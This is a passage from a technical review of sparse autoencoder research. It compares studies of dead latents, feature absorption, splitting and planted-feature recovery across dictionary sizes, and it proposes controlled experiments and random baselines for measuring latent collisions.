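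*SynthSAEBench* reports latents that counted as dead at low L0 but still fired occasionally, and suggests that the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calls a latent alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, instead of checking whether it fires within a time window. Because papers define dead latents differently, the shares they report are hard to compare.

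A dictionary with almost no dead latents can still recover features inaccurately. In a test with 16,384 planted features, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) found that one method left only two latents dead but recovered the features less accurately than another method.

### When every run makes the same mistake

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses agreement between seeds as a stand-in for reliability. An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues gives this some support. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatic explanations of the latents could still score well. Agreement between seeds therefore helped distinguish trained weights from random ones even where explanation scores might not.

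But agreement between seeds cannot reveal an error that the training objective rewards. In the parent-and-child example, the absorbing dictionary has a lower L1 penalty than the correct one, so runs with different seeds will tend towards absorption. When L0 is too low, the best solution mixes correlated features, and training with more seeds will reproduce the mixture. Jin and colleagues' five Batch TopK runs consistently made the same kind of error, with a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.024 on their absorption rates.

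That interval also implies that absorption varies between seeds with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02, so two individual SAEs could differ by 0.05 even if width had no effect.

Giving training runs the same initialization can also make their results look more stable than they are. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their latents to examples from the data, were considered stable, but *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes this to every run having the same initialization. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so that collection can't show how much a collision count varies by chance.

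None of these studies counted collisions separately in each run. The closest evidence comes from Lim and colleagues, who measured how crowded each latent was by its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. In SAEs with k = 64, a stable latent was more crowded than an unstable one in about 82% of random pairs. They had expected the opposite, since a run could divide a crowded region in many ways. The choice of seed therefore does not explain most groups of similar latents. These groups could reflect real subtypes in the model or a way of splitting features that the objective favors in every run.

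Incomplete training also probably doesn't explain why absorption rises with width. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption increases as training continues. The wide SAEs in SAEBench had less training text per latent, so training them longer would probably have made the rise steeper.

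## Two tests of feature recovery as dictionaries grow

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether SAEs find the right features as dictionaries grow, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, SAEs trained on 256 planted features recovered almost none of them. In the other, most latents in a medium-sized dictionary reappeared in every larger one, and some general features that disappeared at one size returned at a larger one.

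### 256 features in 64 dimensions

The first study, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), takes up an open problem from MAIS, a repository to which *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) directs mathematicians. Problem MAIS-O43 is to measure how often SAEs recover, merge or split planted features in 165 settings, with 20 training runs in each. The problem statement fixes the data, the training method and the definition of each outcome in advance. Plascencia ran ten of the settings exactly as specified, for a total of 200 runs, and then ran all 165 with a faster training method.

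The data have 64 dimensions and 256 features with random directions. An ordinary feature is present on one input in 32, with a value between 1 and 2, so each input has 8 features on average (256/32). The features form 128 pairs, and the experimenter chooses what share of them to nest.

Nesting makes child features rare. A nested child appears only if its own 1-in-32 draw and its parent's both succeed, which happens on one input in 1,024. The 262,144 training inputs therefore contain about 256 examples of each child, compared with 8,192 of an ordinary feature. With every pair nested, the average number of features present falls from 8 to about 4. Any effect of nesting in this experiment could be due to this rarity.

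The SAEs use a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Each has 128, 256 or 512 latents and one of five penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01. The problem defines the three outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recovery | Each of the 256 features has its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 |
| Merge | A live latent is almost exactly a combination of two features, and its cosine with each is at most 0.9 |
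| Split | At least two live latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same feature |

Despite its name, a split here is a duplicate-latent collision, because the planted features have no subtypes that the second latent could represent.

A merge is a shared-latent collision, but the criterion is very strict. The unit-length latent must lie within 0.05 of a combination of the two features, so at least 99.75% of its squared length must lie in their plane. A match with a single feature requires only 90.25% of the squared length to lie along that feature. A latent with a cosine of 0.69 with each of two perpendicular features clearly mixes them, but it doesn't count as a merge because about 5% of its squared length lies outside their plane. A latent that combines three features equally doesn't count either. Finding no merges is therefore weak evidence that no latents are shared.

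### Good reconstruction with the wrong latents

None of the 200 runs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merge. Only 44 runs matched any features. Across all 200 runs, 215 of a possible 51,200 features were matched, or 0.42%.

For each feature, Plascencia also recorded the highest cosine similarity with any latent. The median ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the ten settings. With 256 random latents it would be about 0.34, so training had turned the latents towards the features, but most features were still far from matching any latent.

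Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with an error of at most about 0.1% of the inputs' average squared length. The SAEs achieved this by using far too many latents. The share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the share of features present. In the settings with 256 latents, between 75 and 123 were active on an average input, which is more than the number of dimensions. With that many directions, an SAE can reproduce an input closely even if none of them matches a true feature. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Some of the activations may have been negligible, because any value above 0.00000001 counted as active.

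Feature recovery depended strongly on the size of the penalty. With half the pairs nested and 256 latents, an average of 2 features had a latent at a cosine similarity of 0.90 or more when the penalty was 0.0001. The average rose to 23 at a penalty of 0.003 and fell to zero at 0.01.

That last result weakens the main test of nesting, because the runs that varied nesting all used a penalty of 0.01. In those runs, nesting had almost no effect until at least 80% of pairs were nested, when the median cosine fell slightly. But those SAEs had hardly any well-aligned latents even without nesting, so there was little for it to disrupt. In the faster runs, which provide a somewhat better comparison, the best setting without nesting matched 4.6% of features, and the best with every pair nested matched 4.5%.

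### From 256 to 512 latents

The 200 main runs include one comparison of dictionary sizes, with half the pairs nested and a penalty of 0.001. The last row of the table converts the reported densities into numbers of latents.

| | 256 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Median best cosine | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Features with a latent at 0.90 or more | 15.4 | 34.3 |
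| Runs with a duplicate | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Latents active on an average input | 78 | 120 |

The larger dictionary did better on every measure of recovery, although 3.6% is only about nine features per run. Having more latents to choose from explains little of the gain, since doubling the number of random latents would raise the median best cosine only from 0.34 to 0.37. The choice of penalty doesn't explain it either, because the best setting with 256 latents matched only 0.5% of features.

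However, L0 differed between the two sizes because only the penalty was held constant. The wider SAEs used about 120 latents per input to represent an average of six features. An experiment at equal L0 could give a different result.

Finding duplicates with 512 latents but none with 256 does not show that the smaller dictionary was less prone to them, because a feature can have a duplicate only if it has a match. The runs with 512 latents matched about 184 features in total, and at least five of these had duplicates. The nine settings with 256 latents matched only about 31 features in total. At the same rate, about one of those would have had a duplicate.

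### Longer training, a different optimizer and unseen events

Plascencia tested two ordinary explanations for the failure, using the 256-latent setting with the highest median cosine. The first was that training had stopped too early. Doubling training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features above 0.90 stayed at about 23.

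The second was the training method, because MAIS-O43 requires every update to use all 262,144 training inputs, whereas researchers normally train SAEs on small random batches. With batches of 4,096 inputs, the median cosine reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and then stayed there. Twenty runs took less than ten minutes instead of ten hours, which made it practical to run the other settings. None of the 3,300 runs recovered the dictionary or contained a merge. A third of them had only 128 latents, too few to recover 256 features, so only 2,200 tested recovery. Duplicates again appeared only with 512 latents. They occurred in 34 settings, and in at most 30% of the runs in any one setting.

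Zero events in a limited number of runs do not prove that the probability is zero. If an event has probability p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 20 runs in one setting, the bound is 13.91%. For all 200 main runs, it is 1.49%, but this treats ten different settings as if they shared one probability. The bounds cover only random variation in the starting weights, because all the runs used the same planted directions, and runs with the same amount of nesting used the same training data.

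The bounds on full recovery are far too cautious. Even in the best of the ten settings, an average run matched only nine of the 256 features. For merges, the strict definition is a bigger source of doubt than the number of runs.

The experiment covers only one SAE design and omits the methods researchers now commonly use to counter dead latents. Its penalties are weak relative to the size of the features. When a latent points exactly along a feature with a value between 1 and 2, even the strongest penalty lowers its best activation by only 0.01. Plascencia saw the reconstruction error drop sharply within a few thousand updates, after which the penalty term fell extremely slowly. Once reconstruction is good, a weak penalty provides little pressure to find a sparser code.

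### A theory in which larger dictionaries recover more

Peng and colleagues start from the more optimistic assumption that each of a model's representations is exactly a sum of at most K features, which they call atomic, each scaled by a positive amount. The features' directions must be distinct enough that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out.

Their first theorem shows that if the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough, no other exact dictionary uses fewer active entries per input. An exact dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes have at least twice as many active at once. They compare this to someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word to remove the sidewalk.

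The second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Rank the features by p, the share of inputs on which each is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features after the m-th. The theorem guarantees that a near-optimal dictionary with m latents, K of them active, recovers every feature for which

p ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer features pass the test. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features that a smaller one found and add less common ones. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It requires that any two features sometimes occur apart and that the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

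The guarantee covers few features in practice. Suppose the share of inputs containing a feature is inversely proportional to the square of the feature's rank, so the tenth feature is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the first √(m/C) features. Even with C = 1, which is smaller than the proof allows, the theorem covers only 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 latents and 362 for one of 131,072. As a share of dictionary size, coverage falls from 1.6% to 0.3%.

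If frequencies fall in inverse proportion to rank, or more slowly, the theorem does not guarantee a growing list of features. Latent frequencies in the Gemma Scope and GPT-2 SAEs fell this slowly, but they are a poor guide to how common the features are. The theorem therefore explains why larger dictionaries might retain features, but its numbers cannot be used to predict how many.

Simulations gave better results than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight present at once, and trained TopK SAEs of several sizes. When k was also eight and feature frequencies fell moderately steeply, 94 to 96% of the latents at each size had a counterpart with closely matching activations in every larger dictionary. Setting k far too low sharply reduced this share.

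### Nested features in the theory

A third theorem extends the principle to nested features, in families of one parent and two children. Whenever the parent is present, exactly one child is too. A large enough dictionary should have one latent that fires with the parent and one for each child.

The new theorem reaches a different conclusion from the earlier two-feature example, in which absorption was the best solution, because the two make different assumptions. In the example, the parent and the child always had value 1, whereas the theorem allows the child to be stronger than the parent. If the parent has value 1 and the child has value 3, the activation vector is (1, 3). No positive combination of the absorbing dictionary's directions, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), can produce this vector, because neither direction adds more of the child than of the parent. The theorem also fixes the number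 of active latents in advance, so using fewer has no benefit.

A medium-sized dictionary may still lose the parent feature. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a feature family in which every pet is either a dog or a cat.

| Latents for the family | What they represent | Does one latent fire for every pet? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet, with some dog and some cat mixed in | Yes |
| 2 | Pet plus dog; pet plus cat | No |
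| 3 | Pet; dog; cat | Yes |

They call the blended latents molecules. On this account, splitting is an intermediate stage, and the general latent should return when the dictionary has room for all three features. But the third arrangement uses two active latents for each pet, while the other two use one. If the SAE's sparsity constraint rules out the second active latent, a wider dictionary will not bring back the general latent.

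### Persistence in two embedding models

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on text embeddings, each of which is a single vector that represents a whole text. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and about 90 million texts from 13 datasets.

They counted a latent as persistent if every larger dictionary contained a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, using one-to-one matching for each pair of dictionaries. The table gives the results at three sizes. The fourth column shows the results of the same test after retraining only the smaller SAE with k = 128, and the last column shows how many latents had a match in a second run of the same size.

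| Latents | Gemini | Nemotron | Gemini, k = 128 | Gemini, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 43.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 39.3% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries therefore had counterparts at all five larger sizes. If larger dictionaries only divided features more finely, few latents should have had counterparts at all of those sizes.

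The share was lower at 32,768 latents, even though those latents had to match in only two larger dictionaries. Variation between runs accounts for most of the missing matches, since barely half of the latents had a match in a second run of the same size. In the smallest dictionary, by contrast, over 90% of latents reappeared in a second run, but only 59% persisted at every larger size. Many of them were evidently reproducible blends of features that larger dictionaries broke up or replaced.

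A threshold of 0.7 is high enough to rule out chance matches, because even the best of 131,072 random directions in a space of more than 3,000 dimensions would have a cosine of less than 0.1. But it doesn't distinguish a blend from a pure feature. In the pet example, the single blended latent contains twice as much pet as dog or cat, and its cosine with the pure pet direction is 0.82. It would count as persistent even if a larger dictionary had separated its parts. Matching by activation avoids some of this problem. With a minimum correlation of 0.7, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents persisted from the dictionary of 4,096, so most of the result holds.

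A larger concern is that k rose with width. It was 32 for SAEs with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those with up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest sizes. Retraining the smaller SAEs with k = 128 lowered persistence in five of six comparisons, but a large share of latents still persisted. Even with this control, k varied across the series, because some of the larger SAEs used for matching still had k = 64.

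If the recovery principle holds, SAEs trained on different texts should also share their common features. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections, including one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across collections. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%, so similar data alone do not guarantee matching directions. PCA is a weak baseline, though, because two components that explain similar amounts of variance can rotate into each other after a small change in the data.

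Common latents were the most likely to match. At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a persistent latent was more common than a non-persistent one in about 80 to 92% of random pairs. The recovery principle predicts this, but common latents also get more training examples.

A comparison with k-means, which sorts inputs into a chosen number of clusters, bears more directly on splitting. Adding clusters made all of them smaller, but larger SAEs had about as many common latents as small ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. Peng and colleagues also made this comparison with the SAEs' k fixed at 128 for every size, so a rising k does not confound it.

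### Parents that disappear and return

The third prediction was that large dictionaries would contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested it with the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, such as words that begin with "ab", they chose the best latent and threshold on half of the data and calculated its F1 score on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

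Choosing the best latent for each feature gives larger dictionaries some advantage, but scoring on separate data limits it. The matching is also greedy, so one latent can be the best match for two features. Even at the largest size, the same Gemini latent was the best match for words beginning with "ac" and words beginning with "ak", which could mean that the two features share a latent or that one is missing from the dictionary. A separate count included only parent-child pairs matched to two different latents, and it also rose with dictionary size.

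The feature for words that begin with "a" is a clear example of a parent that disappears and returns. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words that the best Gemini latent for "a" detected.

| Latents | k | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" detected 78 to 89% of their words, and the general latent missed most of those words. In the dictionary with 131,072 latents, the general latent worked again and the specific ones were still present.

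The first drop happened while k stayed at 32, so adding latents was enough to cause it at that k. The recovery came with a fourfold increase in k and a 64-fold increase in latents. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. Their control used dictionaries of 512, 4,096, 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents, but not the 2,048-latent size in the table. The control still suggests that the increase in k caused much of the parent's recovery.

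A higher k in a small dictionary therefore preserved general latents but reduced the number of latents that persisted in larger dictionaries, so no single k was best by both measures.

In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a single latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films and toys. The dictionary of 131,072 had separate latents for these subjects. Peng and colleagues reconstructed the old latent's direction from 17 of the new ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. People hoped larger dictionaries would separate subjects in this way, but this is one chosen example, and k again rose from 32 to 128.

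### Embeddings and internal activations

All of these tests used embeddings, but most research on collisions concerns activations inside a language model. An embedding summarizes a whole text for uses such as search, while the residual stream has a separate vector for each token, which carries the information that later layers use. For example, some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence, which has no obvious use in an embedding.

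The assumption that each vector is an exact sum of a few features may also fit embeddings better. The recovery theorem assumes no remainder, but Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 includes one that did not shrink with width.

The wording of the input also matters. When Peng and colleagues embedded the names of cities, no SAE could reliably detect the continent until they put each name into a question such as "what continent is Paris in". In the first-letter test, they embedded each word by itself, which may make its spelling unusually prominent. They suggest testing the residual stream next. The results so far show that persistence is possible in representations from large models, but not that it is typical inside them.

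### How both results can hold

The recovery theorem applies only to dictionaries that are already near-optimal with the right number of active latents. It doesn't cover Plascencia's SAEs, which reconstructed well but used more than ten times the right number of active latents. The theorem describes what a good sparse dictionary would contain, and the planted-feature experiment shows that training doesn't always find one. Because training can miss the optimum, the proof that merging is optimal for two nested features also doesn't predict what these SAEs will learn.

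Two other studies with planted features help locate the difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Batch TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance.

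In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 present at once. They measured recovery as the average cosine between planted features and their one-to-one matches. With 3,072 equally common features, a standard ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE both scored 0.98. With 12,288, the ReLU SAE scored 0.37 and the TopK SAE scored 0.18. Random directions would score at most about 0.14, so the TopK SAE had learned almost nothing about the features.

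The table compares these experiments with Plascencia's. When features have random directions and similar values, the other features typically interfere with any one feature by about √(k/d) times its own value, where k is the number of features present and d is the number of dimensions.

| Study | Planted features | Dimensions | Present at once | Interference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
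| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | Under 5% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | 99.9% with TopK, almost none with three other designs |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 | 768 | 60 | 0.28 | High with ReLU and TopK |
| Choi and colleagues | 12,288 | 768 | 60 | 0.28 | Low with ReLU and TopK |

Dense, crowded data cannot fully explain Plascencia's result, because TopK succeeded on data with more interference and eight times as many features per dimension. The ReLU encoder cannot fully explain it either, because a ReLU SAE succeeded for Choi and colleagues with four features per dimension, as in Plascencia's data, although it used about 67 latents for 60 features. The clearest difference is that this SAE's L0 was nearly correct. TopK would enforce a nearly correct L0 on Plascencia's data too, but it does not solve the problem in general, since it deteriorated faster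 than ReLU as Choi and colleagues added features.

Choi and colleagues recovered nearly all the features, even in their hardest settings, when they replaced the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code for each input, so the failures were not caused by missing information in the data. Applying the search only after training helped when the decoder directions were already good but made almost no difference when they were poor, which means the dictionary has to learn from good codes during training.

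Recovery also depends on how common the features are. In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues made some features thousands of times rarer than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The recovery principle predicts that SAEs learn common features first, and they did so here even though they had enough latents for every feature. In Plascencia's data, every feature except the rare nested children was equally common, so there was no small group of very common features for an SAE to learn first.

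Peng and colleagues provide evidence that larger dictionaries need not keep replacing general features with narrower ones. In the GPT-2 series where the days-of-the-week latent split, L0 rose only slightly as the dictionaries grew, so on their account the larger SAEs may have had too few active latents to represent both the day and the general category.

The same explanation could reconcile Peng and colleagues' first-letter results with those from Gemma 2 2B, where absorption of first-letter features rose with width. The Gemma comparison kept L0 within one broad range, but Peng and colleagues doubled k when they went from 32,768 to 65,536 latents.

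Plascencia found that some SAEs with 512 latents learned the same feature twice while missing more than 90% of the others. Two similar latents may therefore be copies of one feature rather than evidence of two subtypes, and a duplicate doesn't mean that the dictionary has run out of new features to learn.

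## Experiments that would isolate the effect of dictionary size

None of the studies described so far varied dictionary size, L0, training length and seed together, so none can isolate the effect of size on collisions. Plascencia's grid is a partial precedent. Plascencia crossed three widths with five penalties and 20 seeds, but let L0 vary freely. The design proposed in this section combines methods that researchers have already used separately.

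### A grid of four factors

Synthetic data is the best place to start because the experimenter knows the true features. *SynthSAEBench*, from February 2026, is large enough for these experiments. Its standard version has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, including 10,880 arranged in 128 trees of nested features. On average, 34 features are present in each sample. Training an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, a data-centre GPU. All the published runs use 4,096 latents, so they don't show the effect of dictionary size.

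The proposed grid crosses these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Width | 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents |
| L0 | 15, 25, 35 and 45 |
| Training samples | 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion |
| Seed | Five for each combination |

That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 320 SAEs. The widths run from a quarter to twice the number of planted features, so some dictionaries have too few latents and others have more than they need. The five seeds should differ in both starting weights and data order. They need to share the same planted directions so that their latents can be matched, but a few settings are worth repeating with new directions.

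The same 320 SAEs allow several comparisons between widths:

- **Equal L0.** TopK fixes L0 directly. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* includes a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a target.
- **Equal reconstruction error.** For each width, the experimenter plots error and collisions against L0, then reads off the collision rate at a common error. This takes no extra training.
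- **Equal expected updates per latent.** Widths and sample counts both double from one setting to the next. At an L0 of 25, a dictionary of 4,096 latents with 200 million samples and one of 32,768 with 1.6 billion both average about 1.2 million firings per latent.
- **Best L0 for each width.** This is the L0 at which the latents match the planted features most closely. If it lies at the end of the range, the range needs extending.

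Each comparison leaves something uncontrolled, but a width effect with the same sign in all of them would be hard to attribute to L0 or error alone.

Checkpoints from a long training run can't simply be used as short runs. In *SynthSAEBench*, the learning rate falls to zero over the final third of training, so a long run stopped at 200 million samples differs from a run scheduled to end there.

The weak form of the scaling claim is harder to establish than the strong form, because failing to detect a fall in the rate does not show that it is flat. The experimenter has to decide in advance how large a fall would matter. If the threshold is a fall of one tenth per doubling, a rate of 20% at 4,096 latents would have to drop to about 14.6% at 32,768, three doublings later, to meet it. The experiment establishes the weak form only if the confidence interval rules out a fall that large.

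### Rival explanations and what they predict

The table lists what each explanation predicts as the factors change, and one result that would refute it.

| Explanation | Shared latents | Duplicates | Seed agreement | Feature recovery | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling-related failure | Rise or hold steady with width | Rise or hold steady with width | Can stay high, since every run may make the same error | Stops improving with width | Both rates fall with width at equal updates and at each width's best L0 |
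| Wrong L0 | Fall as L0 nears the best value for that width | Fall as L0 nears the best value | Peaks near the best L0 | Peaks near the best L0 | The effect of width is the same at every L0, including the best |
| Reconstruction pressure | Follow error, whatever the width | Rise as error falls | Falls as extra latents fit leftover error | Levels off while error keeps falling | Width has the same effect at equal error as at equal L0 |
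| Under-training | Fall with more samples, most of all in wide dictionaries | Fall with more samples | Rises with more samples | Rises, mainly for rare features | The effect of width stays the same when training is eight times longer |
| Seed variation | No consistent trend with any factor | No consistent trend | Low among colliding latents | Varies as much between seeds as between widths | New seeds reproduce the trend |
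| Measurement artefact | Show the same trend in random dictionaries | Show the same trend in random dictionaries | Unrelated to the collision score | Unrelated to the collision score | The trend is absent from every baseline |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the grid can show how much each contributes. If the effect of width halves when updates per latent are equal across widths, under-training probably accounts for about half of it.

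*SynthSAEBench* provides some evidence that reconstruction pressure can hurt feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained. When planted features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A larger dictionary might have a similar effect.

### Measuring each kind of collision separately

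A single collision score can stay constant while its components move in opposite directions. Suppose shared latents fall from 20% to 10% as the dictionary grows, while duplicates rise from 5% to 15%. The total is 25% at both sizes. Every measure should therefore have one version for shared latents and another for duplicates.

These experiments should report both greedy and one-to-one matching. In their persistence test across dictionary sizes, Peng and colleagues add a useful third kind, *exclusive* matching, which counts a pair only if neither member has another candidate above the threshold. In the earlier example with French, German and the sea, exclusive matching at a threshold of 0.7 pairs none of the features, because latent 1 has two candidate features and the sea feature has two candidate latents.

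Counting those candidates separates the collisions. One latent out of four has more than one candidate feature, and one feature out of three has more than one candidate latent. When Peng and colleagues matched SAEs trained on different texts, exclusive matching lowered the shares only slightly, from 26–59% to 25–57%, which means that few of their matches were ambiguous.

Matching should keep the sign of the cosine, or opposite features will appear to share a latent. It should also use more than one threshold. One of Bal's SAEs recovered 18 features on Linux and 19 on Windows because rounding differences moved one feature across the threshold.

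For duplicates, the nearest-neighbour cosine and the overlap in firing have to agree before two latents count as copies. Interventions can then test the suspected cases:

- If a latent is shared, switching it off should weaken the output for the first feature when only that feature is present, and for the second when only the second is present.
- If two latents are copies, switching off either should weaken the same output on the same inputs. If they represent subtypes, each should matter on different inputs.
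- Steering with the decoder directions of two suspected copies should change the model's output in the same way. On its own this is weak evidence, since latents that fire in different contexts can also have the same effect.

Bal reports both the effect of ablating a latent and how often that latent fires, because an effect of zero can mean either that the latent does nothing or that it was already off. Interventions matter most when the dictionary is poor, because a match's cosine is then a weaker guide to its ablation specificity. The correlation between the cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in Bal's well-trained SAE and 0.47 in the degraded one.

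Shared labels need a separate score. McCann suggests one that takes little compute, which divides a label's usual accuracy score by the number of latents that share the label (101 for "plural nouns"). This penalty grows with the dictionary, so a comparison between widths should use the same number of randomly chosen latents from each. McCann's other test, in which a label has to distinguish one latent from its closest neighbours, takes more compute but avoids most of this problem.

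### Random and perfect dictionaries

Some scores change with width even if an SAE has learned nothing. *SynthSAEBench* measures uniqueness by finding the best-matching planted feature for every latent, then dividing the number of different features found by the number of latents. With N features and L latents that point in random directions, the expected score is about

(N / L) × (1 − e^(−L/N)).

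If each latent represents one of 16,384 features picked at random, the expected number of distinct features divided by the number of latents is 0.88 at 4,096 latents, 0.79 at 8,192, 0.63 at 16,384 and 0.43 at 32,768. At 32,768 latents, even a dictionary that covered every feature could score no more than 0.5, because there are twice as many latents as features. The score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a random dictionary of the same size and the highest score possible at that size. Without those comparisons, a researcher who saw these numbers would conclude that duplicates become much more common with width.

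*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses controls that would also suit collision scores. One is a perfect dictionary, whose decoder directions are the planted features themselves and whose encoder returns their exact values. Another keeps a trained SAE's encoder but shuffles its decoder directions, so the latents fire as before but add the wrong directions to the reconstruction. A score for shared or duplicate latents should be zero on the perfect dictionary, as long as no planted directions are too similar. The experimenter can then merge 5% of the perfect dictionary's features into shared latents, or copy 5% of its latents, and check that the corresponding score rises by the expected amount.

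Nobody has a perfect dictionary for a language model, so experiments there have to rely more on random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting point. In a *frozen decoder* SAE, the decoder directions never change. In a *frozen encoder* SAE, the encoder directions never change, though the thresholds do. In a *soft-frozen decoder* SAE, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

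The table gives results for Batch TopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. Single-latent probing measures how accurately one latent detects a known concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| SAE | Variance explained | Single-latent probing | Editing |
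|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic explanations also scored almost as well for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

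However, the soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, because its limit leaves room for real learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows at most 0.31. Under that limit, the scores dropped to 0.637 for probing and 0.681 for editing, though the editing score was still close to the trained SAE's. Trained SAEs also beat the baselines more often than "match" suggests. With three seeds each, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

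Korznikov and colleagues did not count collisions, but their baselines could be used to do so. A frozen decoder shows how many close directions arise by chance, which should be almost none in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A frozen encoder is the more useful control for tests based on firing because it shows how often features with random firing patterns respond to two concepts.

### SAEs on random models, and shuffled labels

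Another kind of baseline randomizes the language model but trains the SAE normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights were random, some with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As another control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word's usual vector.

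Automatic explanations of latents scored near chance for the noise control. Explanations for random models scored much closer to those for trained models, and the gap between random and trained narrowed as the models got larger. The result held on Pythia-160M for dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the model's width, so adding latents did not make the scores better at distinguishing trained models from random ones.

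Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, which was how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there respond to more abstract properties. It stayed low in random models because most latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

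An SAE trained on the activations of a GPT-2 with random weights would help interpret Ait Hou and Hwa's result that about a quarter of active latents respond to a word regardless of its sense. Such a model has learned nothing about the two meanings of "bank", but its activations still depend on the input word. The SAE would show how high that fraction gets when latents can reflect little more than word form.

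Shuffling the labels would test whether a collision depends on the concepts. One GPT-2 latent was the nearest match for eight of Bal's concepts. To test this collision, researchers could randomly mix the sixteen prompts for each concept, recompute the directions and match them again. If the same latent is still the nearest match for many of these meaningless directions, the collision probably has little to do with the concepts. For word senses, researchers could similarly shuffle the sense labels among the sentences for each word.

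### Planted features of known frequency

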